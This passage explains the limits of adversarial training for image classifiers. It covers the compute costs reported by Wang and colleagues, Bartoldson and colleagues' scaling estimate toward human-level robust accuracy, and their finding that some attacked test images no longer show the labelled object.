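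Computing power is a tighter limit. At Wang and colleagues' reported speed, their 2,400-epoch run takes almost six days on four A100 processors. It used six times the computation of the 400-epoch run and gained 3.5 points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current methods would level off near 90% robust accuracy, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their record network took a little over 10²¹, roughly a billion times fewer.

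Part of that ceiling comes from the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. The original label is no longer a fair target for those images, so neither more data nor better regularisation should be expected to recover it.
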